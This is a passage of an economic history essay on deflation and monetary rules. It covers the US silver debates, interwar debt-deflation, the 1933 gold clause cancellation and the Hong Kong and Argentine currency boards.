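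People keep almost all the gold ever mined, so even a large rise in mining adds slowly to the stock. World mines produced 12 million ounces in 1900 (Brady 2017, *Thoughts on global gold mine supply*), when people already held several hundred million. If the stock was 500 million ounces, that year's output added 2.4 percent. Doubling output from 6 million to 12 million ounces would have raised the stock's growth by only 1.2 percentage points a year. That was enough to offset deflation of 1 or 2 percent. If the economy grew 30 percent a year, prices would halve long before new mines could make a difference.

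The new gold went first to mine owners, their workers and the governments that taxed them. At $20.67 an ounce, the output of 1900 was worth about $250 million, but mining used up much of that value in labour, machinery and chemicals. By contrast, a government that prints notes keeps nearly all of their purchasing power as seigniorage.

### The fight over silver

Congress could make silver into money as well as gold, so debtors who wanted rising prices did not have to wait for new gold discoveries. The Coinage Act of 1873 had ended free coinage of silver, the right of anyone to take silver to the US Mint and have it made into dollars. New silver discoveries were expected to make the metal cheaper, and Calomiris argues that Congress acted to stop the dollar from becoming a silver currency. Hardly anyone objected at first, but in the 1876 election opponents of deflation began calling the act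 the "Crime of '73" and treating it as a plot by creditors.

Even under the gold standard, political bargaining determined part of the money supply. Silver supporters never won back free coinage, but they got two compromises. The Bland-Allison Act of 1878 required the Treasury to buy $2 million to $4 million of silver a month. From 1878 to 1890 this created $351 million in silver currency, half the growth in currency in circulation. The Sherman Silver Purchase Act of 1890 raised new issues to about $4.5 million a month, in notes that the Treasury chose to redeem in gold.

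Free coinage would have gone much further. By the mid-1890s the silver in a dollar coin was worth little more than half a dollar in gold, so silver owners could have turned their metal into full legal dollars and kept the seigniorage. Debtors would have gained as prices rose. At several international conferences between 1878 and 1892, American delegates tried to persuade other countries to coin silver too, which would have raised its value, but they could not agree on terms.

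The last conference ended in December 1892, and by the following spring more and more people were exchanging notes for gold at the Treasury. Calomiris calculates that the silver purchases could not have displaced gold on their own, because the demand for currency was growing by about 4 percent a year, at least as fast as the new issues. Investors were more worried that the Treasury would run short of gold and stop redeeming notes, and that Congress might then adopt silver.

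Calomiris measured this fear by comparing interest rates on 60-day loans in dollars with rates on comparable claims in British pounds, which investors trusted to stay on gold. Lenders who expect the dollar to lose value demand extra interest on dollar loans, so the gap between the two rates reflects the loss they expect. In June 1893 the gap implied that they expected the dollar to lose about 2 percent against gold within 60 days. For example, a 20 percent chance that the Treasury would stop redeeming notes, with a 10 percent loss if it did, gives an expected loss of 2 percent. Calomiris treats the figure as an upper limit because some of the gap may have compensated lenders for risk.

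Farmers and other debtors led the campaign for silver, and lenders' fear that it would succeed raised the interest rates on their loans. Because the dollar stayed on gold, borrowers paid the extra interest without getting the inflation that would have offset it.

President Grover Cleveland persuaded Congress to repeal the Sherman Silver Purchase Act in November 1893. In February 1895, after another run on the Treasury's gold, he arranged for the bankers J. P. Morgan and August Belmont to supply more. Some historians credit that deal with saving the gold standard. Calomiris disagrees, because interest rates on the safest commercial loans in New York never exceeded 4 percent that winter, which suggests lenders did not expect a lasting fall in the dollar.

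The more serious threat after 1893 was William Jennings Bryan's 1896 presidential campaign. Bryan, a Democrat, promised free coinage of silver and accused gold's supporters of crucifying mankind "upon a cross of gold". Fear of silver had begun to affect interest rates again in late 1895. Bryan lost to the Republican William McKinley, and over the next few years new gold gave farmers much of the inflation they had wanted from silver. In 1900 Congress passed the Gold Standard Act, which defined the dollar in gold alone. Calomiris credits the act and the rise in prices with ending the silver movement for good. The act was still an ordinary law, so a later Congress could replace it.

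## The gold standard between the wars: demand-driven deflation and the cancelled gold clauses

Most European governments stopped exchanging their money for gold during the First World War. They returned to gold in the 1920s, and by the end of the decade prices were falling quickly. Output had grown during the deflation of 1873 to 1896, but this time it collapsed, above all in the United States. Borio, Erdem and colleagues (2015), in *The costs of deflations*, report that American consumer prices fell by almost a quarter between 1929 and 1933, while real output fell by almost a third. Total spending therefore roughly halved (0.76 × 0.68 = 0.52), so falling demand drove the deflation. Hourly wages in manufacturing fell by about a fifth, slightly less than prices. An hour's pay therefore bought a little more than in 1929, but unemployment rose from 3 to 25 percent.

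### Why the restored gold standard shrank the money supply

The war had raised prices almost everywhere, but several governments wanted to restore their currencies' old gold values. Gold still cost $20.67 an ounce in the United States, although wholesale prices in the mid-1920s were about 40 percent higher than in 1913. An ounce of gold therefore bought almost 30 percent less than before the war, so existing reserves supported less trade and mining was less profitable. Britain restored its prewar rate of $4.86 to the pound in 1925, when British prices were perhaps 10 percent too high for that rate, and then had to keep interest rates high to avoid losing gold. France chose a rate about four-fifths below its prewar one, which made French goods cheap and attracted gold.

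France's share of the world's monetary gold rose from about 7 percent in 1926 to 27 percent in 1932. By then, France and the United States together held more than half. Neither country let its money supply grow in proportion. Suppose a central bank must hold $40 in gold for every $100 of notes. If it loses $40 million in gold to France, it has to withdraw $100 million in notes. If the Bank of France issues nothing against the gold it receives, the world has $100 million less money but the same amount of gold. Irving Fisher called the competition for reserves a "scramble for gold", and argued in *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933) that prices could not have stayed at their 1929 level indefinitely, because more countries were joining the gold standard and trade was growing.

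Bank failures caused much of the damage in the United States. During four banking panics between 1930 and 1933, depositors withdrew cash and the surviving banks cut their lending. Bordo and Rockoff note that the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate during the panic of 1931 to protect its gold reserves. Friedman and Schwartz estimate that the money stock fell by about a third between 1929 and 1933, even though the monetary base grew. A rule that kept the monetary base constant would therefore not have prevented the collapse.

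### Fisher's debt-deflation mechanism

Fisher tried to explain why some falls in prices feed on themselves. Fisher's account begins with people and firms that owe too much, and proceeds in nine steps:

1. Debtors or their creditors take fright, and debtors sell goods and assets in a hurry to repay loans.
2. As they repay banks, the deposits that those loans created disappear, and people spend the remaining money more slowly.
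3. Prices fall, so each dollar buys more.
4. Businesses' net worth falls even further, because their assets lose value while their debts do not, and some go bankrupt.
5. Profits fall too.
6. Firms that are losing money cut output and jobs.
7. People become pessimistic.
8. They hoard money, which slows spending again.
9. Interest rates fall in money terms but rise in real terms, because prices are falling.

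Fisher thought the order varied in practice and that the steps reinforced one another. The central claim was that people's efforts to repay could leave them owing more in real terms. If debtors repay a share d of their debts and prices fall by a share p, the real value of the remaining debt, as a multiple of the original, is:

(1 − d) / (1 − p)

Real debt rises whenever prices fall by a larger percentage than debts. Fisher estimated that by March 1933 Americans had reduced their debts by about 20 percent, while the dollar's purchasing power had risen by about 75 percent, equivalent to a 43 percent fall in prices. Real debt had therefore grown by 40 percent (0.80 × 1.75 = 1.40).

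That figure depends heavily on which prices one uses. Fisher used wholesale prices, which fell much more than consumer prices. With a 24 percent fall in consumer prices, real debt rose by only about 5 percent (0.80/0.76 = 1.05). The 40 percent figure applies best to a farmer or manufacturer who sold at wholesale prices. For a wage earner with a mortgage, losing work was probably a greater danger than the rise in real debt.

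*Should We Fear Deflation?* (DeLong, 1999) explains why even a deflation that everyone expects can do harm. Nominal interest rates can't fall much below zero, because people can hold cash instead of lending it. If prices fall by 10 percent in a year, a loan at zero interest still costs the borrower 11 percent in real terms (1/0.90 = 1.11). Few investments earn that much in a slump. The speed of deflation determines this cost, while the total fall in prices determines how much wealth passes from debtors to creditors.

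Fisher thought that when prices fall for reasons other than debt, and people owe little, "the resulting evils are much less". But he also thought new inventions commonly caused excessive debt, because they tempt people to borrow for profitable investments. A technological boom could therefore begin with productivity-driven deflation and end in debt-driven deflation. A fixed money supply would rule out Fisher's remedy, which was to raise prices back to the average level at which people had taken on their debts.

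### Countries that left gold

Fisher suggested testing the theory by checking whether depressions spread between countries whose prices were falling under a shared monetary standard, and rarely reached countries that kept their prices stable. When he wrote, Sweden, which had left gold in 1931, had kept its price level within 2 percent of its target for almost two years.

In 1985, Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs compared the change in each currency's gold value between 1929 and 1935 with the change in industrial production across ten European countries. In DeLong's summary, countries tended to fare better the earlier they left gold and the further their currencies fell below the old gold value. In 1991, Ben Bernanke and Harold James used annual data for 24 countries to separate the effect of staying on gold from that of banking panics, and found that both were associated with deeper depressions.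 Borio and colleagues point out that Bernanke and James did not measure debt deflation directly, and only suggested that it might account for some of the large fall in output they could not otherwise explain.

Countries did not leave gold at random. Britain left in September 1931 because it was running out of reserves, and if weak economies tended to leave first, the comparison understates the benefit of leaving. The comparison may also overstate the benefit, because countries that devalued took export sales from those that had not. If every country had devalued together, none would have gained exports this way, but each central bank could still have created more money.

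### Whether deflation slows growth in general

The interwar years are the worst case on record. To find out how typical they were, Borio and colleagues collected annual data on up to 38 economies from 1870 to 2013. The table shows average growth in output per person and counts each year of deflation in each country separately.

| Period | Years of deflation | Growth when prices fell, percent | Growth when prices rose, percent |
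|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 294 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1920–38 | 240 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 1930–33 only | 99 | −2.2 | 0.8 |
| 1947–2013 | 129 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| All periods | 663 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

They also identified persistent deflations, periods of at least five years in which prices fell overall, and compared growth in the five years before and after prices peaked. Growth was 3.6 percentage points a year lower after the interwar peaks. It was only 0.6 points lower after the peaks of 1870 to 1913, a drop that could be due to chance.

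Falls in house and share prices were more closely linked to slow growth than falls in consumer prices were. In the full sample, output growth was about 10 percentage points lower in total over the five years after a peak in house or share prices. Once Borio and colleagues controlled for these peaks, falling consumer prices had no statistically significant link with slower growth, even between the wars. However, this method may understate the harm from deflation, because in Fisher's account forced sales and falling prices push down asset values, and controlling for asset prices leaves that part of the damage out of the estimate.

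Borio and colleagues also found no sign that heavier debts made falling consumer prices more costly. This is weak evidence against Fisher, because the interwar data for that test contained only five peaks in consumer prices. They suggest that the debt effect is small at ordinary rates of deflation. If US prices had fallen by 1 percent a year for three years around 2008, the real value of public and private debt would have risen by about $1.1 trillion. Americans lost about $9.1 trillion on housing and $11.3 trillion on shares in that crisis. But if prices fell by 23 percent in one year under explosive growth, the real value of the same debts would rise by about $11 trillion, about as much as the loss on shares. Average real incomes would also be rising, though many borrowers might not share in the increase.

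*Deflation and Depression* (Kehoe and Atkeson, 2004) had earlier reached a similar conclusion. It divided more than 100 years of data from 17 countries into periods of about five years and found a link between deflation and depression in the 1930s, but virtually none at other times. Nearly 90 percent of the deflations outside the 1930s came without a depression, according to Institut Molinari's *Environ 90% / Nearly 90%*. Across 16 countries in the early 1930s, each additional percentage point of deflation was associated with growth about 0.4 points lower, but the standard error was 0.28, so the true effect could have been zero.

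In *Moderate Inflation and the Deflation-Depression Link*, Benhabib (2006) re-examined this work because it assumed that inflation has the same relationship to growth at every level. If high inflation and deflation both slow growth, a single straight line fitted to all the data may show no relationship.

A more basic objection is that these averages mix the two kinds of deflation. Suppose output grows by 4 percent in half of all deflation years, because productivity is rising, and shrinks by 1 percent in the other half, because spending is falling. Average growth is then 1.5 percent, the same as Borio and colleagues found for 1870 to 1913, even though output shrank in half of the example's years. A weak correlation therefore shows that falling prices do not always come with falling output, but it can't show that a shortage of money is harmless.

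None of these samples contains sustained growth near 30 percent. In their productivity-driven deflations, prices mostly fell by a few percent a year, which gave lenders and borrowers time to renegotiate.

### The gold surrender order and the 35-dollar price

Franklin Roosevelt became president on March 4, 1933, during a run on the banks. *Leverage Risk and Investment* (Gomes, Kilic and Plante, 2023) reports that on the previous day alone depositors took $400 million out of the New York Federal Reserve Bank, more than half of it in gold. Within two days Roosevelt closed the banks and banned the export of gold. On April 5 he ordered people and businesses to sell their gold to the Federal Reserve by May 1, at $20.67 an ounce. On April 19 he announced that the country was off the gold standard.

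The stated aim was to raise farm prices. In May Congress gave Roosevelt three ways to do so. He could raise the official price of gold to as much as $41.34 an ounce, coin silver at the old ratio of 16 to 1, or issue up to $3 billion in new greenbacks (Edwards 2019, *Change of Monetary Regime, Contracts, and Prices*). Debtors had demanded such measures in the 1870s and 1890s, and the president now had legal authority to take them at his discretion.

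Roosevelt chose gold, and from October the government bought newly mined gold at slightly above the world price, starting at $31.36 an ounce and reaching about $34 by December. On January 31, 1934, he fixed the official price at $35, where it stayed until 1971. Foreign governments could still exchange dollars for gold, but Americans could not.

A household that surrendered 100 ounces in April 1933 received $2,067 for gold that the Treasury valued at $3,500 ten months later. Revaluing the nation's gold gave the federal government a profit of about $2.8 billion. This was a form of seigniorage, because the Treasury could create more dollars against the same gold. The higher price also drew gold from abroad, which made the money supply grow rapidly. Edwards notes that most scholars of the Depression consider this change in monetary policy fundamental to the recovery.

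Farmers gained as well. Cotton rose from about 6 cents a pound in early 1932 to 12 cents at the end of 1935, so a farmer who owed $600 could repay it with 5,000 pounds of cotton instead of 10,000. Edwards found that daily prices of cotton and grains responded strongly to the policy announcements. The devaluation can't explain the whole rise, because the government was also paying farmers to plant less, and a drought in 1934 ruined many crops.

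### A 69 percent increase in debts

Gold clauses in most long-term debt contracts were an obstacle to devaluation. Lenders had routinely added these clauses since the Civil War, and they entitled the lender to payment in gold coin or its equivalent value. Gomes and colleagues cite the administration's estimate that the clauses covered about $120 billion of debt, roughly twice the country's annual output. Private borrowers owed about $100 billion of it.

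If borrowers had been forced to honour the clauses, their debts would have risen with the price of gold. The new price was 69 percent above the old one (35/20.67 = 1.69), so a $1,000 debt would have become about $1,693. Prices of goods had risen only slightly since 1933, so almost all of the increase would have been real. On $100 billion of private debt, the increase would have been $69 billion, more than a year's GDP. The immediate burden would have been smaller, because many of the bonds were not due for years. At 5 percent interest, the extra payments would have been about $3.5 billion a year, or roughly 6 percent of GDP.

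On June 5, 1933, Congress cancelled the gold clauses in all existing and future contracts, public and private. Creditors sued, and the Supreme Court heard four cases together in January 1935. The government's lawyers argued so poorly that many observers expected it to lose. The administration drafted orders to close the stock exchanges if the government lost.

In *Norman v. B. & O. R. Co.* (1935), the holder of a railroad bond was due a payment of $22.50 but claimed $38.10 under the bond's gold clause. On February 18, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim by five votes to four, holding that "contracts, however express, cannot fetter the constitutional authority of the Congress". Since Congress had the power to regulate money, private lenders had always taken the risk that it would change the rules.

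Federal bonds raised a harder question, because the government had broken its own promise. John Perry held a $10,000 Liberty Bond, a type of bond sold to finance the First World War. After the government cut the gold in a dollar from 25.8 grains to 15 5/21 grains, he claimed $16,931.25, which represented the same weight of gold as the original $10,000. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Congress had acted unconstitutionally, but awarded Perry nothing. He could not legally have exported gold coins or sold them on a free market, and he had not shown that the dollars on offer bought less than the ones he had been promised. The Court therefore considered full payment "an unjustified enrichment".

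Justice Harlan Stone agreed that Perry should get nothing, but saw no benefit in telling him he had an inviolable right that the court would not enforce. Justice McReynolds wrote for the four dissenters, who considered the measures confiscation of property and a "repudiation of national obligations".

### How investors and firms responded

The ruling let debtors keep money that their contracts had promised to creditors, but some of those creditors seem to have gained too. Randall Kroszner studied how markets reacted, and Chicago Booth's *Is It Better to Forgive than Receive?* summarises the results. On the day of the ruling, shares in firms with debt rose 5 percent and shares in firms without debt rose 3.5 percent. Corporate bonds rose an average of 0.89 percent, even though their owners had just lost the right to $1.69 for every dollar owed. The bonds of the weakest firms rose most.

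Kroszner's explanation is that many firms could not have paid the extra 69 percent. Suppose a bond is worth $90 if the gold clause is cancelled but only $85 if it is enforced, because enforcement would bankrupt the firm. If investors see a 20 percent chance of enforcement, they pay $89 before the ruling, and the price rises to $90 when the court cancels the clause. Some of the actual increase may reflect relief that the uncertainty was over. Federal bonds with gold clauses fell in price because few investors doubted that the government could have paid in full. Cancellation therefore cost creditors most when the borrower was financially able to honor the clause.

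The two years of uncertainty also reduced investment. Gomes and colleagues compared about 500 public industrial firms with different amounts of gold-clause debt. In 1933 and 1934, such debt reduced the average borrower's annual investment by an amount equal to 2.6 percent of its buildings and equipment. The effect disappeared after the ruling. These firms also paid more to their shareholders in those two years, which suggests they had the cash to invest but expected bondholders to receive much of the return. The threat of enforcement explains about a third of the decline in the firms' capital over the two years.

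*The U.S. Debt Restructuring of 1933* found that after the federal government broke its promise to repay its debt in gold, the Treasury could sell new bonds almost as easily as before, at a marginally higher cost. Investors had few safer places to put their money, because Britain had already left gold and many other borrowers were in default.

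## Currency boards in Hong Kong and Argentina: the same kind of rule, kept and abandoned

Like a gold standard, a currency board promises to exchange its money at a fixed rate, but for another country's currency instead of gold. Hong Kong has run one since 1983, at about HK$7.80 to the US dollar. Argentina adopted a similar system in 1991, at one peso to the dollar, and abandoned it in January 2002. Prices fell for several years under both. *IMF's Independent Evaluation Office Announces Release of Report* describes the Argentine crisis as among the most severe of recent currency crises.

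### How a currency board works

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) runs the city's currency board. Under the board's basic rule, set out in HKMA's *A Modern Day Currency Board System*, the monetary base may change only when foreign reserves change by a matching amount.

Suppose a currency board has issued HK$80 billion in notes and coins, and banks keep another HK$3 billion in accounts with it to pay one another. The board holds US dollars worth HK$83 billion. Investors then move HK$2 billion out of the city. Their banks pay that sum to the board and receive about US$256 million.

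| HK$ billion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US dollar reserves | 83 | 81 |
| Notes and coins | 80 | 80 |
| Banks' balances with the board | 3 | 1 |
| Monetary base | 83 | 81 |

The base shrinks by only 2.4 percent, but banks lose two-thirds of the balances they need for payments. They compete to borrow what is left, so interest rates rise, and the higher rates draw some money back. If high rates last, people borrow and spend less, and prices and pay fall until local goods are cheap enough to earn more dollars abroad. When dollars flow in, the board creates money to buy them, so interest rates fall and prices tend to rise.

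These flows can be unrelated to output. In May 2025, investors bought Hong Kong dollars partly to buy local shares, and the HKMA had to supply them. Banks' balances rose from HK$44.6 billion to HK$173.4 billion in a month, and overnight interest rates fell almost to zero, according to *Monetary Stability*, a chapter of the HKMA's annual report for 2025. Investors then borrowed Hong Kong dollars at these low rates to earn higher interest in US dollars. By the end of August, the balances had fallen back to HK$54.1 billion.

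If output doubles and no extra dollars arrive, a currency board can't create money to match. But a growing economy usually attracts dollars by exporting more or drawing in investors. For its first fourteen years under the link, Hong Kong grew quickly and still had higher inflation than the United States. HKMA's *Hong Kong's Currency Board Today* (2002), by its deputy chief executive Tony Latter, describes a common reason for this. Rising productivity raises wages, and higher wages raise the price of services that people can't import.

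A fixed exchange rate also ties the prices of traded goods to prices abroad. If the United States fixed its money supply and its output grew by 30 percent, dollar prices would fall by 23 percent. Traded goods in Hong Kong would become cheaper too, even if the city's output had not grown. Its firms would get lower prices without having more to sell, so productivity-driven deflation in America could cause demand-driven deflation in Hong Kong.

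Hong Kong also imports American interest rates. The HKMA uses a formula to set the rate at which it lends to banks overnight, which is at least half a percentage point above the bottom of the Federal Reserve's target range. Latter acknowledged that this link made money looser than ideal during Hong Kong's boom of the mid-1990s.

The board earns seigniorage because it pays no interest on notes and coins but earns interest on the dollars that back them. Hong Kong had about HK$649 billion in notes and coins at the end of 2025. At 4 percent interest, the government's Exchange Fund would earn HK$26 billion a year on the reserves it holds against them. Most of the rest of the HK$2.04 trillion monetary base is HKMA bills and notes, which pay interest.

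### The attack of 1998

The Hong Kong dollar had floated since 1974. In September 1983, during talks between Britain and China over the territory's future, a panic drove it down to HK$9.60 per US dollar. The government fixed the rate at HK$7.80 on October 17.

In July 1997 Thailand stopped defending its currency, and several other currencies in the region collapsed. Norman Chan, who ran the government's later stock market operation, describes what followed in HKMA's *Asian Financial Crisis* (2019). Speculators borrowed Hong Kong dollars and sold them, hoping to repay the loans after a devaluation. On October 23 the overnight interest rate briefly reached almost 300 percent, which made the bet too expensive. The one-month rate stayed above 10 percent for months, while house and share prices fell.

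The following year, hedge funds found a way to profit from those high interest rates. They borrowed about HK$30 billion in advance and also bet on a fall in the stock market. If they then sold their Hong Kong dollars, the board's rule would push up interest rates and shares would drop, so the funds could make money even if the link survived. Joseph Yam, then head of the HKMA, estimated in *Defending Hong Kong's Monetary Stability* (1998) that the loans cost the funds HK$4 million a day. A 1,000-point fall in the stock index would earn them HK$4 billion, enough to pay that interest for 1,000 days. Yam complained that they were exploiting the board's passiveness.

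The government first used its savings to stop interest rates from rising. It had to fund a budget deficit, so the HKMA exchanged some of the government's foreign currency for the Hong Kong dollars that speculators were selling, which left the monetary base unchanged. One-month rates were only about 10 to 11 percent in early August, compared with 19 percent in an attack that January, according to *Monetary Stability* in the HKMA's report on 1998. Yam denied that the HKMA had departed from currency board discipline. The base did remain fully backed, but the government had offset an outflow that would normally have raised interest rates.

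Over ten trading days from August 14, the government spent HK$118 billion on shares in 33 large companies. This was 18 percent of the Exchange Fund, according to the South China Morning Post. On the last day the HKMA was almost the only buyer, and the stock index closed 18 percent above its level before the operation.

According to Yam, Milton Friedman thought the government had gone crazy. Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, doubted that officials could tell manipulation from ordinary speculation. Webb-site's *Government Stock Market Intervention* (1999) raised a similar objection. The attack ended, but Hong Kong was also lucky with the timing. Russia defaulted on August 17, and banks withdrew credit from hedge funds, which forced the funds to close their positions across Asia. By August 2000 the government had recovered HK$72.5 billion and still held shares worth about HK$175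 billion, according to HKMA's *The wicked month of August* (2000). That was a gain of roughly HK$130 billion for the public reserves.

### Hong Kong's deflation

*Price rises end 5 years of deflation* (2004) reports that consumer prices in Hong Kong were lower than a year earlier in every month from November 1998 to June 2004. The figures below for prices, homes and unemployment come from *Price Formation and Deflation in Hong Kong* (Genberg and Pauwels, 2003). The wage figures come from the Hong Kong Government's *Hong Kong 2003* and exclude managers and professionals.

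| Hong Kong | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | 1998 | 2003 | −17 percent |
| Home prices (index) | 104 (late 1997) | 35.5 (mid-2003) | −66 percent |
| Money wages (index) | 150.6 (Sept. 1998) | 146.6 (Sept. 2003) | −2.7 percent |
| Real wages (index) | 104.4 (Sept. 1998) | 118.6 (Sept. 2003) | +13.6 percent |
| Unemployment | 2.1 percent (late 1997) | 8.7 percent (mid-2003) | +6.6 points |

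Workers who kept their jobs gained from falling prices, but less than these figures suggest. *Recent Developments in Labour Earnings in Hong Kong* (Fan, 2003) found that the average working week rose from about 47 hours to 49, often without full pay for the extra time. When the longer hours are counted, hourly pay fell by about 6 percent, roughly three times the official decline. Employers also cut bonuses and benefits, and less-skilled workers were the most likely to be laid off.

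Genberg and Pauwels's broadest price measure implies that total spending in Hong Kong fell by about a tenth in six years, if output grew by about 2.5 percent a year, in line with their estimate. Falling demand therefore caused at least part of the deflation. The price measure fell by 14.7 percent in the first three years. Their model would have predicted a fall of 1.9 percent without new shocks and 9.4 percent with foreign shocks alone, so foreign shocks account for 7.5 percentage points, or about half the decline.

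Many of Hong Kong's neighbours had made their goods cheaper by devaluing. Hong Kong's prices had to fall instead, and by 2002 they had dropped 22 percent relative to American prices. Devaluing to HK$10 per US dollar would have had the same effect at once if local prices had not changed.

Homebuyers suffered the largest losses. Someone who paid HK$3 million at the peak with a 70 percent mortgage owed HK$2.1 million, before any repayments, on a home worth about HK$1 million by mid-2003. By then 105,697 mortgages, held by 22 percent of borrowers, were larger than the home's value, according to HKMA's *Residential mortgage loans in negative equity* (2004). HKMA's *Negative Equity* (2003) counted nearly 4,000 repossessed homes for sale over the previous twelve months. Cuts in American interest rates helped those who could keep paying. Borrowers whose homes were worth less than their loans paid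 about 3.9 percent interest on average, but because consumer prices fell by 2.6 percent that year, the real interest rate was 6.7 percent.

Tenants gained because rents fell by about 40 percent. HKMA's *Deflation (1)* (2002) attributes about half the fall in consumer prices to rents. However, Genberg and Pauwels found no sign that house prices caused the wider deflation. In their data, house prices responded to wages, other prices and American interest rates. The two findings are compatible, because rents can account for much of the fall in a price index even when something else is pushing rents down.

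Latter (2003) pointed out in *Deflation* that Hong Kong's real output had grown considerably since 1998. Once the recovery reached the housing market, it quickly helped homeowners too. By June 2004, only 28,264 mortgages exceeded the value of the home.

### Who can change Hong Kong's rule

The Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution since 1997, requires full backing for the currency but doesn't set an exchange rate, so officials have been able to revise the board's operating rules without a vote in the legislature. In September 1998 the HKMA formally promised to exchange banks' balances for US dollars at HK$7.75. It also made it easier for banks to borrow from it against its own bills, so that a small outflow would raise interest rates less sharply. From April 1999 it moved the promised rate to HK$7.80 in daily steps of HK$0.0001, as the HKMA's *Milestones of Monetary Reform* records.

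The rules still set no firm limit on how far the currency could rise. By 2005 investors were buying Hong Kong dollars, betting that China would raise the value of the renminbi and that Hong Kong would follow. In May the HKMA set limits of HK$7.75 and HK$7.85 per US dollar. The Financial Secretary, a senior minister, agreed to the change after the HKMA consulted an advisory committee, according to the HKMA's *Refinements to the Operation of the Linked Exchange Rate System* (2005).

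The link was still in place in late 2026. The HKMA raised its base rate to 4.25 percent on September 17, one day after a US rate increase, according to Financial News' *Hong Kong just raised rates into a year of strong economic growth* (2026). Reuters' *Hong Kong Monetary Authority leaves interest rates unchanged, tracking Fed move* (2026) reports that the currency stood at HK$7.8452 to the US dollar on October 29, close to the weak end of its permitted range.

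That August a securities trade group had asked the government to study a wider band and a link to a basket including the renminbi, the euro and gold, according to 金融界's *香港业界建议研究港元联汇改革* (2026). It complained that Hong Kong had been forced to follow rapid American rate rises for two years, but the September increase was Hong Kong's first in more than three years, and the HKMA had cut its rate three times in 2025. The group was right, though, that the link leaves Hong Kong's interest rates largely to the Federal Reserve.

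### Argentina's Convertibility Law and its loophole

Argentine consumer prices rose by more than 1,300 percent during 1990. In March 1991 Congress passed economy minister Domingo Cavallo's Convertibility Law. It fixed the exchange rate at what soon became one peso to the dollar and required the central bank to hold reserves equal to its monetary base. Annual inflation fell to 17.5 percent in 1992 and almost to zero by 1996.

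The rules let the central bank count the Argentine government's dollar bonds for up to a third of this backing. To back a monetary base of 15 billion pesos, the bank could hold $10 billion in foreign assets and $5 billion in these bonds. The bonds were likely to lose value just when people doubted the government and wanted dollars. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The Role of the IMF in Argentina, 1991-2002* calls the system "currency board-like".

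Even full backing would have covered only the monetary base. By 2001 about 70 percent of bank deposits were in dollars, and banks had lent many of those dollars to households and firms that earned pesos. The fixed exchange rate made these loans look safe, but a devaluation would make them much harder to repay.

Argentina's exports became less competitive after January 1999, when Brazil, its largest customer, devalued. The figures below come from INDEC, the national statistics institute.

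| Argentina, percent | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 3.9 | −3.4 | −0.8 | −4.4 | −10.9 |
| Change in consumer prices, December to December | 0.7 | −1.8 | −0.7 | −1.5 | 40.9 |
| Unemployment in October | 12.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 18.3 | 17.8 |

Total spending in Argentina fell by about a tenth between 1998 and 2001, a similar fall to Hong Kong's but in half the time. In Hong Kong, most of the fall came through lower prices, and output kept growing. Argentina's prices fell by only 4 percent, and most of the adjustment came through lower output.

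The recession also cut tax revenue. Public debt rose from about 41 percent of GDP in 1998 to more than 60 percent in 2001, and most of it was in foreign currency. In July 2001 the government cut public salaries and pensions above 500 pesos a month by 13 percent.

Provinces were short of pesos too, so several paid their employees and suppliers partly in small-denomination bonds that circulated like cash. The best known was the patacón, which Buenos Aires province issued from August 2001 and accepted for taxes. The national government issued a similar bond, the Lecop. When it began retiring these bonds in 2003, nearly 8 billion pesos' worth were in circulation. The Convertibility Law limited what the central bank could issue, but other public bodies had created money with no dollars behind it.

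Cavallo, who had returned as economy minister in March 2001, also began changing the rule. Under a law passed that June, the peso would be tied half to the dollar and half to the euro once a euro was worth a dollar. A separate scheme gave exporters a more favourable exchange rate. Both measures were meant to help exporters, but they also gave depositors reason to doubt that one peso would remain worth one dollar.

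### The deposit freeze and the two conversion rates

Depositors withdrew more than a fifth of their money from the banks during 2001. On December 1 the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. Days later the International Monetary Fund (IMF) held back its next loan payment to Argentina. After deadly riots, President Fernando de la Rúa resigned on December 20. His successor stopped payments on much of the public debt, and in January 2002 Congress ended the peso's link to the dollar.

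On February 3 a decree by President Eduardo Duhalde converted dollar bank loans into pesos at 1 peso per dollar and dollar deposits at 1.40. The peso kept falling, and by the end of the year a dollar cost about 3.40 pesos. The government linked the converted deposits and loans to consumer prices but exempted most family mortgages.

The example household has $10,000 in the bank and a $30,000 mortgage on its home. The last column ignores interest, repayments and small later adjustments to the mortgage.

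| | Before | After conversion | Dollar value at the end of 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | $10,000 | 14,000 pesos, rising to about 19,600 with prices | $5,800 |
| Mortgage | $30,000 | 30,000 pesos | $8,800 |

The household lost about $4,200 of its savings but owed $21,200 less, so it gained about $17,000 overall. If it earned pesos, its mortgage payments took about the same share of its income as before. Without the conversion, the mortgage would have cost 102,000 pesos, more than three times as much. A neighbour with the same savings and no mortgage lost 42 percent of them in dollar terms. The neighbour could still buy more in Argentine shops with those savings than before the devaluation, because local prices had risen much less than the dollar. But the government delayed repayment of many larger deposits, in some cases until 2005.

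The conversion also helped some firms that did not need relief. Suppose an exporter earned dollars and owed $1 million to a local bank. By the end of 2002 the price adjustment had raised the converted debt from 1 million pesos to about 1.4 million, but the exporter could repay that with about $412,000. The government gave the banks bonds to cover the gap between the two rates, so taxpayers bore part of the cost. People who had moved their dollars abroad before the freeze kept all of them. Those with neither savings nor loans gained nothing from the conversion, and prices rose much faster than most wages. By INDEC's count, the share of city residents living in poverty rose from 38 percent in October 2001 to 57.5 percent a year later.

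Argentina's courts, like the American courts in the gold clause cases, had to decide whether the government could rewrite private contracts. Many depositors won early orders for repayment at the market exchange rate. In the Massa case of December 2006, the Supreme Court upheld the conversion of dollar deposits into pesos but added price adjustments and 4 percent interest. By then the total was worth about as much as the original dollars, so depositors who had held out recovered most of what they had lost.

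### Why one board survived and the other did not

Flexible wages were probably not the main reason Hong Kong's currency board survived. Latter considered the city's wages more flexible than those elsewhere, but the official wage index fell by less than 3 percent in five years. Rents fell much further, and employers saved money by cutting jobs and benefits and lengthening hours. Hong Kong's prices still adjusted faster than Argentina's, which limited the loss of output.

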